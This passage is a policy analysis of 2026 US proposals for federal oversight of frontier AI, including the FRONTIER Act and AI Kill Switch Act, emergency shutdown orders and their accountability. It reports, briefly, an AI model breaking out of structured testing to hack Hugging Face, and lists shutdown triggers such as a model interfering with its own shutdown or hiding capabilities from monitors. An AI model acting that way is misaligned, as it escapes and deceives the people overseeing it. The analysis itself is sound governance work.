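- reports from technical staff at regular intervals, whenever the project scales up its computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability
- emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders can trigger
- a way for staff to dissent through a representative who keeps their names secret
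- a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe and is separate from the people managing that risk

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

These measures would help with honest mistakes but would do less about the conflict of interest. The same government would build the models, use them and decide whether they were safe, much as the AEC did with nuclear technology. The board is the strongest protection on the list, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably fire members who voted to stop. The dissent channel would ensure that the project's leaders heard about safety problems, but it wouldn't make them act. The AEC's leaders heard their staff's complaints about safety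 research and still spent the money on breeder reactors.

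## What would make official power over AI accountable?

In June and July 2026, OpenAI and several members of Congress proposed ways to put federal oversight of frontier AI into law. None of the four main proposals would make a company wait for official approval before releasing a model, but two would let a cabinet secretary shut a model down in an emergency.

### The four proposals

On 4 June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would write CAISI into law for three years and authorise $100 million a year for it, about ten times its reported budget. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their safety plans and hire auditors licensed by CAISI. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that these duties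 wouldn't apply to most companies that merely use AI. The draft has no section on emergency shutdowns.

The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating AI model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks the ban on state laws would make it do more harm than good. He would accept a narrower deal in which federal rules replaced only the state rules that do the same job.

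In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved closer to that deal with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which limits state rules for developers, mainly those on disclosure, audits and incident reports. The bill grew out of the earlier draft and has three sponsors from each party, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

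The bill would put oversight under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to publish draft rules and invite comments. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places greater duties on larger developers.

| Developer, measured over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
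| Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also register, publish and follow a safety plan, and hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a loss of control, help with a weapon, or a crime or cyber attack that the model carries out without human oversight. An order could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, so the bill would give officials more direct control over development than they had in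 June.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the head of CISA. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Large developers would have to keep the technical means to shut their models down. The Secretary could order a shutdown after a "covered incident", such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its capabilities from its monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage.

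The bill excludes anything that happens in "structured testing", which is how OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face began, even though the press presented the bill as a response to that incident. The Secretary could argue that the exclusion no longer applies once a model escapes from the test. Congress could avoid that dispute by rewriting the definition.

OpenAI's own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI would recommend changes but couldn't block a model, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

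In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that these rules would bind companies least when CAISI is busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a short extension when it misses a deadline. She also warns that Congress could cancel state laws years before anyone works out how to run the new evaluations. OpenAI doesn't define "severe risk", though its duties to evaluate models and protect whistleblowers depend on the term. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

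Anthropic took a different view from OpenAI. On 10 June it proposed a testing system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests. Two days later the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's newest models with no such system in place.

### Which safeguards do they include?

Critics of the June shutdown asked for published criteria, written reasons and court review. Time limits on emergency orders would help too, because officials would have to justify a restriction again to keep it. The FRONTIER Act has some version of all four. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding based on current facts. The Kill Switch Act sets no time limit, so an order could stay in force until the Secretary or a court ended it.

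Neither bill lets Congress override an order. Adding that power would be difficult because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting against it. It has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. Congress would have more control if an order expired after, say, 60 days unless both houses voted to extend it.

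The bills also don't require reports from inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. An inspector general with a security clearance could check whether officials finished testing a model before restricting it, and whether they treated similar models alike. But Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in his first week back in office, so the reports would be more reliable if Congress also protected the people who write them.

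The table applies the five accountability tests to each proposal as if Congress had enacted it.

| Test | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act draft | AI Kill Switch Act | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a statute? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are the criteria public? | Mostly, though officials could keep their testing methods private | Mostly, through public rules for auditors | Partly; the bill lists the incidents, but some are very broad | Not yet; key terms have no definition |
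| Do officials give reasons? | Yes, but they publish only final orders | Partly, in summaries of audit findings | Partly, in a report to Congress | Yes, in findings the developer publishes |
| Can the developer appeal? | Yes, but usually not to a court until there is a final order | No special procedure, and no shutdown power to appeal against | Yes, to the Secretary and an appeals court | It can reject CAISI's advice |
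| Is the decision-maker independent? | No; the Secretary decides and runs the hearing | Weakly; the Secretary appoints CAISI's director | No; the Secretary reviews his own order | Partly; CAISI would develop its methods with the companies |

The FRONTIER Act is the most accountable of the proposals that would let officials stop a model. OpenAI's plan looks accountable partly because it gives officials so little power. All four proposals are weakest on independence. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* criticizes Lieu's bill on this point because the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch.

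### The June shutdown under the FRONTIER Act

Howard Lutnick would still have made the decision if the FRONTIER Act had been law when Amazon reported the Fable jailbreak. He would have had to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but could have overruled any objection.

He would probably have started with a provisional order, which needs only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk and takes effect immediately. Before issuing it, he would have had to give Anthropic a chance to respond and fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The table assumes Anthropic challenged the order on the first day.

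| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Lutnick serves the order, and Anthropic asks for a hearing and for him to withdraw it |
| 15 June | Last day for Lutnick to send the order and its basis to four congressional committees |
| 26 June | Last day for him to answer the request to withdraw it |
| 12 July | Last day for him to decide the case after a hearing |
| 19 July | The provisional order lapses if he has rejected Anthropic's challenge on 12 July but not issued a final order |
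| After a final order | Anthropic can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days |

Under the bill, Anthropic would have been much better off in some ways. The order would have had to describe the danger, list any fix that would remove it and state the conditions for lifting the restriction. At the hearing, Lutnick would have had to show Anthropic all the information he had relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. He would also have found it harder to ask for promises about later models, because the bill requires him to lift an order once the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

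But he lifted the actual controls after 18 days, and under the bill no judge would normally have heard the case by then. The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until there is a final one, unless the claim is that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. That exception doesn't seem to cover a claim that one order punished a company for its speech. A provisional order can last up to 45 days, and the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases is 49 days. An official could therefore keep a model offline for most of its time at the frontier, then let the order lapse before a court could review it.

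Anthropic would have had a strong case at the hearing. A few software flaws and one demonstration attack fall far short of an impending disaster with more than 50 victims or $1 billion of damage. Help with a cyber weapon counts under the bill only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could have shown that other models on the market gave the same help. Lutnick could have replied that the bill's separate exclusion for public information doesn't cover anything that comes from another AI model of this kind. The bill should specify whether help available from other models counts as publicly available, because that could decide a case very like Fable's.

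Lutnick might also have avoided the bill altogether. It would make emergency orders the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But his June letter cited the danger of foreign military intelligence obtaining the models. He could have given that reason again, argued that the bill didn't apply, and used export controls as before. Congress could close this gap by extending the rule to any national security restriction on releasing a model to the American public.

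The Kill Switch Act would probably not have helped him. It requires an incident to have happened, and researchers finding a jailbreak is not one of the kinds of incident it lists.

### Secrecy, speed and political control

Officials can't publish everything they know about a dangerous model, but they can tell the company more than they tell the public. The FRONTIER Act lets them black out parts of a final order if they describe what they removed and why. They don't have to publish provisional orders, so customers might never learn why a model disappeared. Officials could publish a short notice giving the model, the type of danger and the order's expiry date without revealing much to attackers.

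The bill may, however, require too much disclosure at the hearing. It has no exception for classified material, so the Secretary would have to show Anthropic any secret intelligence he had relied on. He might leave that intelligence out of his case, even if it were his best evidence. American courts already compromise in some national security cases by letting lawyers with security clearances read evidence that their clients can't see.

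The two bills solve different parts of the conflict between speed and procedure. The Kill Switch Act gives a developer 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary five days to answer, and the developer can go to the appeals court without waiting for a final order. The FRONTIER Act makes orders expire. A law combining immediate orders, review by a judge within about a week, and automatic expiry would suit a fast-moving industry better than either bill alone.

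There is a good argument for letting a politician make the final decision. Shutting down a model can disrupt hospitals and allies as well as the developer, and experts on jailbreaks have no special authority to weigh those harms. Voters can punish a president for a bad decision, but only if they find out what his experts advised. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to attach a technical assessment to his final finding only if he has published relevant testing methods, which gives him a reason not to publish any. If the bill required a written assessment signed by the Under Secretary in every case, the Secretary could still disagree but would have to do so on the record.

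A president could probably fire an expert who wrote an unwelcome assessment, so whistleblower protection matters too. The Great American AI Act draft would protect workers only if they report a suspected violation of law. Bullock thinks this is too narrow, because legal work on AI could still be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers.

### Government testers or private assessors?

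The FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act draft both rely on private organisations that the government licenses and developers hire. Bullock, writing about an Illinois law with a similar system, warns that auditors paid by AI companies will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks strong federal rules on licences and conflicts of interest could prevent this.

The FRONTIER Act would make oversight of AI somewhat more accountable. An assessor would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for a softer version first. The assessor would lose its licence if models it had approved were inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough fix. That would give assessors a reason to report faults. But they would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and the bill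 doesn't clearly require developers to follow their advice. Still, the bill is much stricter than the White House accord, which lets companies choose their auditors and has no licensing system.

Khan questions whether private assessors are necessary. Governments usually use them when there are too many inspections for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government testers could start sooner, wouldn't depend on the companies for fees, and could use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. The $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act draft comes to $20 million for each of five labs, although CAISI would have other work to pay for. Khan expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them far more. Many of those experts would come from the labs, and she notes that OpenAI's plan has no rules on conflicts of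 interest for them.

Government testers also have political bosses. Officials have already told CAISI to pause its public reports, and a future administration could order it to be lenient with a favoured company. Private assessors might be harder to silence, though they would still need a licence from the Commerce Department.

The best arrangement is probably to split the work between government staff and private assessors. Government staff should test for dangerous abilities such as hacking, where they have information that nobody else has. Private assessors could check whether a company follows its own safety plan, which requires less access to secret information. The government should assign each assessor and pay it from a fee on all large developers, so that no company could pressure its assessor by threatening to hire another. The draft already lets CAISI charge large developers for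 its costs.

### Would formal licensing favour large firms?

A licensing system in which nobody could release a frontier model without approval would probably favour large firms. Google could wait two months for a decision while selling other products, but a start-up with only one model would have nothing to sell and would still have to pay its engineers.

The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by placing the heaviest duties on the largest companies. A start-up wouldn't have to hire an auditor until it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years, and by then an audit would be a small part of its budget. Khan warned that audits and evaluations under OpenAI's plan could become a "tollbooth" for companies trying to reach the frontier, but this concern applies more to rules with a low or vague threshold.

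Under the bill's registration duty, large developers couldn't train or operate a frontier model unless they had filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The bill gives officials no power to refuse a properly completed statement, so the duty isn't a licensing requirement. But China's system also began as a filing requirement, and a later Congress could add conditions to this one.

### The case against a new statute

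Opponents of a new law can make a strong case from the bills. Lutnick's June order rested on a doubtful reading of export control law, and a judge might eventually have struck it down. The FRONTIER Act would replace that doubtful authority with clear authority, extend it to training and internal use, and back it with prison terms of up to 10 years. If officials sometimes abuse their power, Congress may not want to give them more, which strengthens Crews's case for relying on liability, contracts and insurance instead.

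A statute could also become outdated quickly. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so the rules would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power. Mistakes in the text could last for years, as the EU has found with its definition of a serious incident.

Others object mainly to what states would lose. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that states should continue to lead on AI protections. Congress could meet that objection by leaving state laws alone while still placing limits on federal officials.

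Doing nothing wouldn't free companies from official control, though. The Commerce Department would keep its export powers, and companies would still have good reason to obey informal requests. Bullock also argues that regulators need years to build expertise, so a government that waits for a disaster will have to improvise again. People who distrust any new regulator would do better to support a short law than to oppose all legislation. The law could forbid officials to use export controls, procurement powers or informal threats to delay a domestic release, without creating a new shutdown power. That would prevent a repeat of June, but it would leave officials with very little power to act if a company refused to withdraw a dangerous model.

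### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress begins on 3 January. Democrats will control both houses, putting Trahan and Lieu in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. House Democrats' commission on AI criticised the Great American AI Act draft as inadequate, according to McGuireWoods, so Democrats will probably ask for stronger federal duties and give up less state law in return.

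Trump could veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. He has an obvious reason to oppose one of the FRONTIER Act's most useful provisions, which limits the president's powers. Democrats might have to choose between a law that binds only the companies and no law.

They won't need his signature to investigate. From January their committee chairs can subpoena the August framework and the evidence behind the Fable order, and call Lutnick to testify. The administration could resist in court for months, but AI companies that received the same requests would probably answer sooner.
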